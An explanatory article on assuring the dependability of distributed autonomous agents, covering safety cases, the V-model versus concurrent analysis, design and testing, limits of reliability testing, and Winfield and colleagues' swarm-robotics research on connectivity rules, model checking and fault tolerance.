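# Assuring dependable distributed autonomous agents by analysing, designing and testing concurrently

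## Dependability, safety cases and the order of engineering work

Distributed autonomous agents are robots, vehicles or programs that share a task or a space and choose their own actions based on what they sense or the messages they receive from each other. Examples include drones that fly in formation, fleets of driverless taxis and teams of language-model programs. Engineers call a group of agents a swarm when its members act on local information without a central controller.

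Assurance is the planned work that gives people justified confidence that a system meets its requirements. In the textbook version, analysts first decide what could go wrong, designers then produce something that avoids it, and testers finally check the result. Engineers who build safety-critical systems tend to do all three concurrently, so that a finding in one activity can change the others. They have a further reason to do so with groups of autonomous agents, because much of a group's behaviour comes from interactions among its members that nobody programmed directly.

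### What dependability covers

Dependability is the degree to which reliance on a system's service is justified. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), count a system as dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than its users can accept. Dependability includes both reliability, meaning continuity of correct service, and safety, meaning the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. The two can conflict, since keeping a robot on its charger prevents it from harming anyone but also from doing its job.

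The same taxonomy distinguishes faults, errors and failures, which people mix up in ordinary speech. A fault is a cause, such as a wrong line of code. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the event in which users stop receiving correct service. A fault can lie dormant until an unusual input activates it, so a long run of good behaviour may be weaker evidence of dependability than it seems.

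A service can fail because the system departs from its specification or because the specification itself is wrong. Engineers therefore verify a system, or a model of it, by checking it against its stated requirements. They also validate the system by checking that it serves its purpose in the real setting, because a system can pass verification while following a mistaken specification.

Two more terms, safety and liveness, describe behaviour over time. A safety property means that a system does not do what it must not; for example, the robot never strikes a person. A liveness property means that a system does what it should, such as eventually delivering the medicine. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, cites a result from theoretical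 computer science that any claim about dependability can be broken down into safety claims and liveness claims. A team that proves only that its robots never collide still has to show that they complete their tasks, because robots that stand still also never collide.

### A small safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, which led to recommendations that operators argue explicitly for the safety of their systems. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for one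 application in one environment.

In an invented example, a hospital robot carries medicines along ward corridors at one metre per second. The claim is that, on dry floors, it never runs into a person who is walking towards it. The reason is that the robot brakes whenever it detects anything within three metres ahead, which leaves it enough room to stop. It takes 0.2 seconds to react and then half a metre to stop, so it travels 0.7 metres in 1.2 seconds. A person walking briskly, at 1.5 metres per second, covers 1.8 metres in that time. Together they cover 2.5 metres, so the robot stops with half a metre to spare. The evidence consists of braking trials on hospital flooring, recordings of how reliably the sensor detects people at three metres, and an inspection of the code that limits the speed.

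Suppose a cleaner mops the floor and the braking distance doubles. The robot now needs 1.2 metres and 2.2 seconds to stop. The walker covers 3.3 metres in that time, and the two collide. All the evidence is still true, but the reasoning depended on the floor being dry, so the claim should include the words "on dry floors".

Tate and colleagues extend the same structure from safety to every aspect of dependability. For example, the claim that an aircraft will not crash into obstacles depends in part on a lower-level claim that it can detect man-made structures in flight. They also show how the limits of a claim could guide licensing in stages. A reconnaissance drone that navigates less well in high wind might first receive a licence for light winds over flat ground, then separate licences for stronger winds and for obstructed terrain, and only later a licence for both together. Real arguments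 have many more layers, and guidance from the University of York covers how to build them for autonomous systems.

### The V-model

Engineers often draw the order of their work as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements to a design for the whole system, then to designs for its components. Engineers build the components at the bottom. The right side runs up through tests of the components, of the components joined together, and of the whole system, to the customer's decision whether to accept it. Each level of testing checks the work against the level of design opposite, so a tester who finds a defect knows which document to go back to.

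The scheme has been used for decades, and the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 is based on it. Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, point out that it assumes engineers know the requirements at the start, can divide them into properties of separate components, and can establish that the whole system is correct by working upwards from its parts. They consider these assumptions unrealistic even for complex systems with no autonomy, because engineers usually build such systems by modifying older ones.

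The shape of the V also delays bad news. A mistake in the requirements, at the top left, meets its own test at the top right, after everyone has built on it. Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, estimated the price for projects resembling a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite:

| Phase in which engineers find the requirements error | Relative cost of fixing it |
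|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3–8 |
| Manufacture or build | 7–16 |
| Integration and test | 21–78 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 |

Software engineers have long repeated similar figures as a general law, but the evidence for software is weaker. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation of the law to one 1981 book and its related works. They also examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that late fixes did not consistently or substantially take more effort than early ones. All the projects used the same disciplined development method, so the result may not hold for less disciplined teams. The method was a product of the institute that employed two of the four authors. The study also covers only software. For a robot fleet, whether late fixes take more effort probably depends on what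 has to change, because new code can reach five hundred robots overnight, while a new sensor means recalling them.

A stronger objection to finishing the analysis first, independent of cost, is that many hazards exist only because of design decisions. Hazard analysis looks for states or events that could lead to harm, and nobody can list the ways a robot might hurt someone while reversing until a designer has decided that it will reverse. An analysis finished before the design therefore describes a different system from the one that is built. Tate and colleagues warn that later changes to requirements or architecture can invalidate arguments that certifiers have already accepted. Each such change then requires a "double effort" to make the system work again and to re-establish the case for it.

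### The loop

In the concurrent alternative, analysis, design and testing run at the same time, and the process specifies what each group must give the next. Analysts give designers the hazards they have found, the safety and liveness properties that the design must preserve, and the assumptions behind them. Designers give testers something to run, which may be only a simulation early in a project, and predictions of how it will behave. Testers report measurements and any unpredicted behaviour to the analysts. The safety case records the current argument, so when a measurement changes, the team can see which claims the evidence no longer supports.

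In one turn of the loop for the hospital robot, the analysts might assume a stopping distance of 0.7 metres and the designers choose brakes to match, but the testers then measure 1.2 metres on a wet floor. The analysts recalculate and find that the claim fails. Halving the robot's speed would make it hold, since at half a metre per second on a wet floor the robot stops in 0.35 metres and 1.2 seconds, and the gap between robot and walker shrinks by only 2.15 metres. But deliveries would take twice as long, so the designers would have to check whether the liveness requirement still holds. Alternatively, they could keep the speed and restrict the claim to dry floors, but the claim would then depend partly on the cleaning staff. A 2005 paper applied a loop of this kind to a swarm of laboratory robots.

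Several groups have tried to turn the loop into a standard process. In *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) repeat the V, feeding data from simulation and real operation into each pass. They leave each project to supply its own safety argument, but their survey shows why projects cannot skip it. Tesla has a fast loop between operation and design. It runs new driving software silently in customers' cars and uses more than 200 automatic triggers to collect cases where its perception seems wrong, for use in retraining. Yet Ullrich and colleagues found that Tesla publishes nothing about the safety argument for moving from silent testing to actual driving. Sifakis and Harel note that software engineers have moved from the V-model to agile methods, in which design and coding go hand in hand, but say that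 the problem of finding a rigorous replacement "remains entirely open".

A loop of analysis, design and testing can also fail between one activity and the next. Tate and colleagues describe a bug in the Boeing 787's ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts the aircraft's position. Developers had a check that scored whether data packets were aligned correctly, and they built it into the product as part of a routine for handling misaligned packets. The change was sensible, but they set no standard for how the new routine should behave and did not monitor it in testing, so they did not know how often packets became misaligned or how long the equipment took to recover.

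### Why testing cannot carry the argument alone

If testers could run a system for long enough, the rest of the argument might seem unnecessary. A short calculation rules this out for the most demanding requirements. Suppose that a system fails at random at a constant rate of r failures per hour. The probability that it survives T hours without failing is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with rate r would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

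e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, so rT ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3/r.

Demonstrating a rate of one failure per thousand hours takes a run of 3,000 hours, which is easy. Demonstrating one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand robots running day and night would need 342 years, and a single failure in that time would raise the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r. The calculation also assumes that nobody alters the system during the run, so strictly, each new version starts again from zero.

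Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, applied ordinary statistics to life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a typical requirement for such software, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, and calculated how long testers should expect to wait for one failure. The answer was about 114,000 years with ten copies on test and 114 years with ten thousand.

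Butler and Finelli then considered getting round the problem with a statistical model that projects how reliability will improve as programmers find and remove bugs. They applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment. In one program the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. They concluded that engineers must either settle for more modest reliability targets or give up demonstrating the extreme ones by experiment.

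Autonomous agents are also hard to test because nobody can list the situations they will meet, however long the tests run. Engineers know in advance the general character of the inputs to a flight-control program, whereas an autonomous agent interprets its surroundings and decides what to do about them. Tate and colleagues concluded in 2016 that traditional developmental and operational testing will not generally be enough to establish that autonomous systems are safe and effective. In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, also for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate (2019) argued that the normal sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests cannot cover every decision an autonomous system may face. Tate proposes to abolish the boundaries between those stages, and between them and systems engineering, and to accumulate evidence throughout development and use.

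That evidence has to include the system's reasons for acting. Tate's example is a vehicle that hits a tree. The vehicle may have failed to detect the tree, detected it without recognising it as a tree, not represented trees as impassable, planned a bad path around it, or hit it deliberately to avoid something worse. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and testers cannot tell them apart from a log that records only the impact. If testers can show that a system avoids trees for the right reasons, they have some grounds to expect it to avoid trees in places where they haven't tested it.

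This is the most persuasive part of the proposal and also the hardest to carry out. Sifakis and Harel stress that much of the perception in current autonomous systems comes from neural networks whose internal workings engineers cannot readily explain. Tate and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say in advance how to approach every step. Testing is still necessary, and Sifakis and Harel regard simulation and testing as the only realistic way to assess an autonomous system as a whole. Tests can refute a claim, support a claim about moderate failure rates, and check the assumptions on which a mathematical proof depends.

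### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose the hospital in the invented example buys a second, identical robot, and the two meet head-on in a corridor too narrow for them to pass. Each detects an obstacle at three metres and brakes as designed. They stop 1.6 metres apart and stay there indefinitely, because each is correctly waiting for the other to move.

A programmer who checked either robot against its specification would find no defect. Both robots maintain their safety property, but both have failed the liveness property, which requires each robot to eventually deliver its medicines. If the blocked corridor delays a patient on a trolley, this failure is also a hazard. Tests of one robot would probably not have revealed it, because each wait would have ended when people walked past or staff moved the trolley.

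Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions between agents and that nobody wrote into any single agent. Designers often want it, as when simple robots gather into a useful formation, but in the corridor example it is unwanted. Sifakis and Harel describe another unwanted case, in which four vehicles reach a four-way stop, each strictly obeys the right-of-way rule, and all four wait for one another. They judge that a system of dozens of agents spread over a large area will have some undesirable emergent properties, even if engineers have shown each agent to be safe on its own.

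The obvious repair requires another round of analysis, design and testing. If each robot waits ten seconds and then reverses to the last doorway, two identical robots will reverse together, set out again together, and meet in the same place. If each waits for a random time instead, one will usually move first and the other can go through. But a reversing robot may hit somebody walking behind it, and the original safety argument covered only what lay ahead. The analysts now have a new hazard to assess, the designers may need to add a rear sensor, and the testers need trials with two robots and then with three, since a third may already have stopped behind.

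### What distribution adds

Each agent in a distributed system acts on a partial view. The hospital robot can detect only what is within range of its sensor, which excludes the robot around the corner. Decisions that are reasonable given local information can be bad for the group, and no agent has enough information to detect this. Sifakis and Harel argue that local sensing is often not enough for effective autonomy and that agents need a wider view, such as a shared map with current traffic. Agents usually get this wider view through messages.

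Messages can get lost or arrive late. Suppose the two robots settle the right of way by radio, and one instructs the other to reverse. If no reply comes, the sender cannot determine whether the instruction or the acknowledgement was lost. If a position report arrives two seconds late, the robot that sent it may have moved two metres since. Engineers can design for both loss and delay, but the safety case must then state how much of each it allows for, and testers must deliberately introduce that much.

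Using several robots makes a system safer only if they fail independently, so that when one breaks down, the others carry on. A common-cause failure is the failure of several agents at once from one shared cause, such as a faulty update or a floor surface that makes every copy of the same sensor fail. Butler and Finelli show how much independence matters. Consider a system in which three versions of a program vote on each output, running once per second, and each version is wrong once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the voting system fails within an hour is about one in a hundred million. Without that assumption, the chance could be as high as about one in a hundred.

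Experiments have contradicted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli report a study in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. If separately written programs fail together, robots running identical copies of one program are even less likely to fail independently. Adding robots is therefore a weak way to meet the 3/r requirement, because a thousand robots in the same building on the same day do not provide a thousand independent trials.

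After a distributed system fails, investigators may not find the explanation in any single place. In the corridor, each robot's log shows an obstacle, a correct stop and a wait, and the explanation appears only when somebody compares the two logs with their clocks aligned. Finding such combinations before a failure is even harder. If each of ten robots can be in any of twenty situations, the group has about ten trillion joint states. Sifakis and Harel note that proof methods which work for a fixed arrangement of components run into fundamental limits when the number of components may vary. Engineers also cannot yet simply add up safety cases for the individual agents. Tate and colleagues found that even the literature on safety, the most advanced part of the field, offered little concrete help in combining approvals for separate modules into approval for the whole system.

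## A robot swarm that surrounds a target

In *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering*, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini (2005) worked out what the analysis, design and testing used for safety-critical systems would involve for a swarm of small wheeled robots. They argued that the three activities should run concurrently and iteratively, and called the resulting discipline swarm engineering. They concluded that some of the tools it needed existed but most did not. Their example swarm can surround an object, as a future swarm might surround a chemical leak, although no robot's program contains an instruction to surround anything.

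### How the robots stay together

Each robot has a short-range radio, sensors that detect nearby obstacles, and a sensor for the target. It does not know its own position or the direction of any other robot. It drives straight ahead, broadcasts a short message at intervals and listens for messages from others. If it loses contact, it turns 180 degrees and drives back. Once it regains contact, it picks a new heading at random. Two robots that follow this rule wander about but stay near each other.

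If robots in a larger group turned back after every lost contact, they would end up in a tight clump, so the rule has to specify which losses matter. Nembrini and Winfield, in *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots*, describe two versions. In the simpler one, a robot turns back when its number of neighbours falls below a threshold called alpha. This can fail when a single radio link joins two halves of the swarm. If the robots at each end of the link have enough other neighbours, neither turns back when the link breaks, and the swarm splits. A larger swarm has more places where such a link can form. In simulation, the swarm was still connected at the end of 85% of runs with 20 robots, but only 66% of runs with 60.

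In the second version, each robot also broadcasts a list of its neighbours. When robot A loses contact with robot B, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours can still hear B, and turns back if that number is no higher than a threshold called beta. With beta set to 2, A turns back unless at least three of its neighbours can still hear B. In simulation, this setting was enough to keep the swarm together.

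One further rule makes the swarm approach a target. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini explain in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* that a robot that senses the target sets its beta to infinity, so that it turns back after every loss. The sensor registers only whether the target is in view, and other robots can block the view. The robots on the near side therefore cling together and barely move, while those behind wander around them until they too sense the target and start clinging. Each repetition shifts the swarm slightly towards the target. Even in the best simulations, the swarm made only about a twenty-fifth of the progress of a single robot driving straight there. When the swarm arrives, the attraction to the target and the avoidance of obstacles together spread the robots around the target until they enclose it. Nembrini and Winfield demonstrated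 the approach and the enclosure only in simulation.

### Analysing one robot

For the individual robot, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini used a form of argument that goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The analyst looks for a quantity that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, then shows that the system's own motion always reduces it. A marble in a bowl is the usual illustration. Friction keeps taking energy from the marble, so it must come to rest at the bottom, and nobody has to trace its path to know this. For a robot that has to reach a goal and avoid a hazard, the 2005 paper conjectured the function

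V = (distance to goal) / (distance to hazard).

V is zero at the goal and grows without limit as the robot nears the hazard, so a robot that always reduces V ought to do both jobs. A short calculation confirms the half about avoidance, provided that the hazard is a fixed point. Call the starting value V₀ and the distance between goal and hazard D. If V never rises, the distance to the goal is never more than V₀ times the distance to the hazard. The two distances must also add up to at least D, because no route from goal to hazard is shorter than the straight line. Together these give

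distance to hazard ≥ D / (1 + V₀).

Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from its goal, with the hazard 2 metres ahead on the direct line. Then D is 8 metres and V₀ is 5, so the robot never comes closer to the hazard than 8/6, or about 1.3 metres. The guarantee is useful as long as that margin is larger than the robot and the hazard.

A falling V does not guarantee that the robot reaches the goal. The same robot could drive directly away from both the goal and the hazard. After 8 metres it would be 18 metres from the goal and 10 from the hazard, so V would have fallen from 5 to 1.8, and it would keep falling towards 1 as the robot drove on. Lyapunov arguments usually exclude such cases by requiring a quantity that grows without limit as the system moves far away, but this ratio does not grow that way. Walls would also stop the robot from driving away indefinitely, but the designers wanted a swarm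 that could work in open space.

The ratio can also rule out sensible moves. Suppose two hazards stand 2 metres apart and the goal is 10 metres beyond the gap. Using the distance to the nearer hazard, V is about 2.9 when the robot is 5 metres short of the gap and 10 when it is in the middle, so a robot that may never let V rise cannot go through.

The conditions are even harder to meet in a swarm. Most of the hazards are other robots, and when one of them drives towards a robot, V may rise whatever that robot does. In the enclosure task, the robots must also approach the target without hitting it. If the goal and the hazard are the same point, V equals 1 everywhere and cannot fall.

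Control engineers now often use a Lyapunov function for reaching the goal and a barrier function, which *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents as its counterpart, for staying safe. A barrier function alone does not guarantee that the system reaches its goal. In an example from *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (2026), one keeps a moving point out of an unsafe region but leaves it stuck far from its goal. *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2025) establishes when a single function can do both jobs. Everywhere on the edge of the safe region, there must be a single control action that both makes progress towards the goal and moves the system inwards. If no single function can do both jobs, any pair of separate functions will conflict somewhere. The theorem assumes a bounded safe region, which rules out the robot that drives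 away for ever. The kind of function sought in the 2005 conjecture can therefore exist, but the simple ratio guarantees only avoidance, and only of stationary hazards.

### Analysing the whole swarm

Even a complete proof for one robot would not show that forty robots stay together. Existing mathematical models predicted the average number of robots in a swarm doing each activity. They typically assumed that a robot's next state depends only on its present state and perhaps on how long it has been in it, and that robots are spread evenly over a known area, so that the chance of an encounter follows from their density. Neither assumption held for Winfield, Harper and Nembrini's swarm. Its robots must remember their previous neighbours to notice when they lose one, and they move in unbounded space, so there is no known area from which to calculate a density.

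The 2005 paper could still put a bound on the swarm's area, because this takes only geometry. If N robots form one connected network and each radio reaches r metres, no two robots can be more than (N − 1)r apart, and their radio ranges together cannot cover more than Nπr². Twenty robots with a range of 2 metres can therefore span at most 38 metres and cover at most about 250 square metres. A planner could use these figures to decide how much floor to clear. But they hold only while the swarm is connected, and whether it stays connected is the most important safety question. They also do not show that the swarm will ever reach its target.

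In 2008, Winfield, Liu and colleagues published a model that fitted the alpha version of the rule in *Modelling a Wireless Connected Swarm of Mobile Robots*. They handled memory by dividing the robot's activities more finely, so that "driving forward with seven neighbours" and "turning back with four neighbours" became separate states, and they handled unbounded space by measuring everything from the position of one robot.

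Winfield and colleagues set the radio range to 2 metres, the robots' speed to 0.15 metres per second, and the time between neighbour checks to 3 seconds. Two robots driving directly apart separate by 0.9 metres between checks, so any neighbour more than 1.1 metres away could be out of range by the next check. If neighbours are spread evenly between half a metre, where avoidance begins, and 2 metres, about 74% are in that outer ring. From fractions like this, and from estimates of which way neighbours are likely to be heading, they calculated the chances of gaining and losing a neighbour. They then wrote equations for the average number of robots in each state.

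The model helps to explain why the swarm neither scatters nor collapses. A robot with fewer neighbours than roughly the alpha threshold is more likely to gain a neighbour than to lose one, and a robot with more is more likely to lose one. The model correctly predicted the most common number of neighbours in simulations of 40 robots at each of three settings of alpha. It also takes no longer to calculate for a larger swarm, whereas simulation became impractical much beyond 40 robots.

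With alpha at 5, the model predicted the number of robots that had lost all contact reasonably well. At 10 and 15, it predicted that no robots would have few neighbours or none, but some simulated robots did. Winfield and colleagues put this down mainly to the model's assumption that robots are evenly spaced, which is least accurate at the edge of the swarm, where robots get lost. The model also assumes that a robot loses only one neighbour at a time, which is doubtful when three-quarters of its neighbours could leave before the next check. A designer could reasonably use the model to choose a threshold, but not to support a safety argument that no robot will stray. The model did not include movement towards a beacon, and Winfield and colleagues had tested it only against simulated robots.

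### Designing without a fixed diagram

Engineers often describe a design with a data-flow diagram, in which boxes stand for processes and arrows for the data that pass between them. In a conventional control system the arrows are fixed, so an analyst who finds a wrong value can follow them back to its source. In a swarm, the arrows between robots appear and disappear as the robots move. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini therefore proposed data-flow diagrams whose arrows change over time.

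Such a diagram can still specify that, under the beta rule, two robots are linked whenever they are within range, and that a link carries only a robot's name and its list of neighbours. A reviewer can check what one robot does with a list it receives, but checking the group is much harder. Twenty robots make 190 pairs, and any of those links may come or go, so the reviewer has to reason about long sequences of different diagrams.

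The larger gap was that nobody had a method for deriving each robot's rules from the desired group behaviour. In the V-model, designers divide system requirements into requirements for each component. They cannot divide "surround the target" this way, because no robot is responsible for a fixed share of it. Instead, they have to propose a rule, see what the group does and revise the rule.

The two versions of the turn-back rule illustrate the process. Nembrini and Winfield present the alpha version as a step towards the beta version. Simulated swarms that followed the alpha rule sometimes split. An analysis using graph theory, the mathematics of networks, traced the splits to single links, so the designers added the exchange of neighbour lists to detect those links before they broke. They could not have completed this hazard analysis before the design, because the hazard came from a particular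 rule. Analysing, designing and testing a swarm concurrently is therefore almost necessary, at least until somebody finds a way to derive the rules directly.

Adjusting a rule is also difficult, because one number affects everything the group does. When Nembrini and Winfield placed obstacles between the simulated swarm and its target, groups of 10 and 20 robots with beta at 2 found their way through. Large swarms with beta at 2 tended to break in two, because the robots that had already passed through pulled away from the rest. With beta at 1, swarms tended to fall apart even without obstacles. With beta at 3, swarms of more than seven robots held together too tightly to pass through the gap and stayed in front of it. The setting that best keeps the swarm together (the safety property) can therefore prevent it from reaching the target (the liveness property), and the best value depends on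 the number of robots and the width of the gap.

### Testing the swarm and its members together

Robots that turn in random directions never repeat a run exactly, and none of them can tell when the group has finished its task, so tests of a swarm have to be statistical. Nembrini and Winfield counted a simulated run as a failure if the network stayed broken for more than 1,000 time steps. They did ten runs for most settings, but five per setting for the movement towards a target. At 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% per run, and five out of five with a rate of up to 45%.

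Physical tests were harder to arrange and less successful. Seven real robots following the beta rule typically lost contact with one another after about two minutes. An average run lasted about 35 message exchanges, compared with 1,000 in a successful simulation. Nembrini and Winfield traced the problem largely to the infrared obstacle sensors. These all worked on the same frequency, so robots picked up each other's signals and swerved to avoid things that were not there. The simulations had included random sensor errors of up to 10%, but these did not make connectivity as poor.

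A robot tested alone would not have shown this fault. This supports a useful finding in the 2005 paper, that testing the whole swarm also tests each robot. Almost everything a robot responds to comes from other robots, so the swarm generates many test inputs by itself. In the simulations for the 2008 model, 40 robots checked their neighbours every 3 seconds for 10,000 seconds in each of ten runs, making about 1.3 million decisions for each setting of alpha. If the decisions were independent, by the 3/r calculation any situation that arises more often than about once in 440,000 decisions would probably have occurred at least once.

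They are not independent, however, and the swarm does not encounter all situations equally often. Robots hardly ever had very many neighbours, especially with alpha at 5 or 10, and the measured probabilities for those cases had very large error bars. This did not concern Winfield and colleagues, because robots usually had between zero and about twice alpha neighbours. Their reasoning is fair for a model of average behaviour but less reassuring for a safety argument, because robots that sense the target cling to all their neighbours, so the task itself probably produces the dense crowds that a freely wandering swarm seldom forms.

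A test with healthy, identical robots would also miss every configuration in which a neighbour has broken down or is running an older version of the program. Sometimes, and more often in large swarms, two halves of the swarm are joined by a single link. Each robot involved can follow its rule correctly while the swarm splits, so a tester who checks each robot against its program will record a pass. Testers would have to set up such cases deliberately, for example by starting the robots in two clusters joined by one link, and judge the result by what happens to the group.

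### Checking every possible run

Mathematical checking can cover configurations that tests miss. It starts with an exact description of what the group should do. Winfield, Sa and colleagues wrote one for a simplified alpha rule in *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, also from 2005. Temporal logic adds expressions such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. They proposed to specify each robot, including its safety and liveness properties, combine these into a specification of the swarm, state the desired group behaviour, and then try to prove that the swarm specification implies that behaviour. The developer could respond to each result, including a failure to prove anything, by changing either the robots or the expectations.

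One of the properties that Winfield and colleagues specified required that, from some moment on, every robot always has at least k neighbours. They acknowledged that a swarm could satisfy this property after splitting up. For example, if k is 4, forty robots in eight separate groups of five would satisfy it. Even a correct proof of this property would therefore not show that the swarm stays together. Their proofs were also at an early stage, and the software took a relatively long time to produce them.

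By 2012, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues had moved on to model checking, in which a program explores every state of a formal model to see whether a property holds. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, they placed the robots on a small square grid whose edges wrap round, so that a robot leaving on the right reappears on the left. They checked whether every robot eventually regains contact whenever it loses it.

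Dixon and colleagues wanted to cover every state, which limited them to swarms of only two and three robots. On a grid of 5 by 5 squares, one robot has 25 positions, 4 directions and 2 modes, or 200 states. Two robots have 40,000 joint states and three have 8 million. On the largest grid, 8 by 8, three robots have about 134 million joint states, and forty would have around 10¹⁰⁸.

The results depended on how the model treated time. When robots took turns to move, or when one could run ahead of another, every case failed, even with two robots. When all the robots moved at once, every case with two robots passed and every case with three failed. Dixon and colleagues had expected the loosest timing to be the most realistic, since real robots share no clock. They chose simultaneous movement instead, because real robots travel at almost the same speed and check for contact several times per movement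 step. This reasoning is plausible, but the two-robot cases pass only if robots move simultaneously, and the researchers adopted that assumption after the alternatives had produced failures unlike anything the real robots did.

In one failure with three robots, two drive north, one directly behind the other, while a third beside them drives south. After one step the third has lost contact. It turns round and follows the others, but all three travel at the same speed, so it stays two squares behind them for ever. The leading pair never turn back, because each still has the other as a neighbour. Neither doubling the radio range nor requiring two neighbours instead of one fixed the problem. Dixon and colleagues reproduced the failures in a separate simulation and recognised the flaw, already known from larger swarms, that the beta rule was designed to remove.

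The model checker had therefore found a fault that was already known, which is a reasonable test of a new method. Dixon and colleagues also proved that such a failure on a small grid will occur on any larger one, if it does not depend on the wrap-around. But passing the check with a few robots does not guarantee passing it with more. With four robots, the property becomes too weak, because two separated pairs would satisfy it. The method also shows only whether a failure is possible, whereas probabilistic model checking, which engineers later used on a robot cloakroom, estimates how likely it is.

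### Whether emergence makes validation harder

Winfield, Harper and Nembrini claimed in 2005 that systems which rely on emergence should, in principle, be no harder to validate than other complex systems. They also admitted that no tool could rule out unwanted emergent behaviour. The two statements are compatible because the first is only a comparison, and nobody can list every harmful interaction in a large conventional control system either. A swarm robot also has the advantage of a program short enough for one person to check thoroughly.

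The comparison seems fair for behaviour that engineers want. They can define what counts as staying together, run the swarm many times and count the failures, as they would with any other system whose behaviour varies. The comparison is less convincing for behaviour they want to exclude. Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2006 that establishing safety begins with identifying all possible undesirable behaviours. Analysts can do this for breakdowns by going through a robot's parts one at a time, but they have no such list when every robot is working properly and the harm comes from how the robots interact.

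According to the 2006 paper, a design error at the level of the whole swarm can also only be an error in the specification of the group's behaviour. The chase with three robots does not fit this. The group's requirement that every robot regain contact is consistent, and it is achievable because under the beta rule the leading pair would have noticed the loss and turned back as well. Each robot also obeyed its own specification. The mistake was in deriving the robots' rules from the group's requirement, a step for which no method had been found in the 2005 paper. Engineers who check the two specifications separately will not see this mistake.

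Model checking can expose such a mistake only if somebody has thought of the property to check. Splitting was an obvious candidate because the rule was meant to prevent it. Nembrini and Winfield found a less obvious failure when they put obstacles into the simulation and the swarm stalled in front of a gap because it held together too well.

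## A robot swarm that becomes less reliable as it grows

The analyses described so far mostly assumed that every robot was working, but real robots break down. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, deliberately broke real robots and concluded that beyond a certain size, adding robots makes a swarm less reliable. Swarm researchers have often assumed instead that breakdowns hardly matter, reasoning that if the robots are interchangeable and none is in charge, a swarm should survive losing a few, and a larger swarm should survive losing more. Winfield and Nembrini (2006), in *Safety in Numbers*, had earlier examined this assumption theoretically and largely accepted it.

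### Listing what can break

In failure mode and effects analysis, a common form of hazard analysis, the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and works out what each failure would do to the whole system. Winfield and Nembrini applied it to the swarm that surrounds a target. The list was short because the robots are identical and share no central equipment. A robot could lose its motors, radio, obstacle sensors, target sensor or control program, or everything at once. Winfield and Nembrini considered how each failure, in a small number of robots, would affect five group behaviours: staying together, keeping the radio network connected, approaching the target, avoiding obstacles and surrounding the target.

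Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm and nine had minor effects, such as a robot with a broken radio wandering off. The other six had serious effects, all caused by a robot that cannot move but still transmits. Its neighbours keep treating it as a member of the swarm and turn back rather than lose contact with it, so it anchors them in place. A robot that loses all power harms the swarm least, because it transmits nothing and the others drive round it.

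Winfield and Nembrini concluded that swarms deserve their reputation for robustness, and that their fault tolerance "comes for free". Only six of the 30 combinations were serious, but that count gives every combination equal weight. The six involve all three behaviours that require the swarm to travel, and a swarm sent to contain a chemical leak needs all three.

The same paper contained another warning. Suppose that a swarm fails if even one robot anchors it, or if every robot dies. If each robot has a probability p₁ of becoming an anchor and p₆ of dying, the reliability of N robots is

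R = (1 − p₁)^N − p₆^N.

With p₁ at 0.001 and p₆ at 0.1, the best swarm size is only three or four robots. Winfield and Nembrini treated this result cautiously, and simulations had suggested that a swarm could sometimes pull free of an anchor. Finding out how often this happened and how long it took required experiments.

### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield used ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots, and a rule derived from the earlier swarm's simpler turn-back rule. Each robot flashes infrared light 80 times a second and uses the flashes it receives to estimate the direction of the swarm's centre. It steers away from anything close. After 2.5 seconds without having to avoid anything, it turns towards the estimated centre.

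The swarm's task is to reach an infrared beacon. As in the earlier swarm, a robot senses only whether the beacon is in view, and robots at the front shade those behind. A lit robot keeps slightly further from its neighbours than a shaded one, and this difference moves the whole group towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. A single robot cannot tell where the beacon is, and the experiments showed that the swarm needs at least five robots to move towards it.

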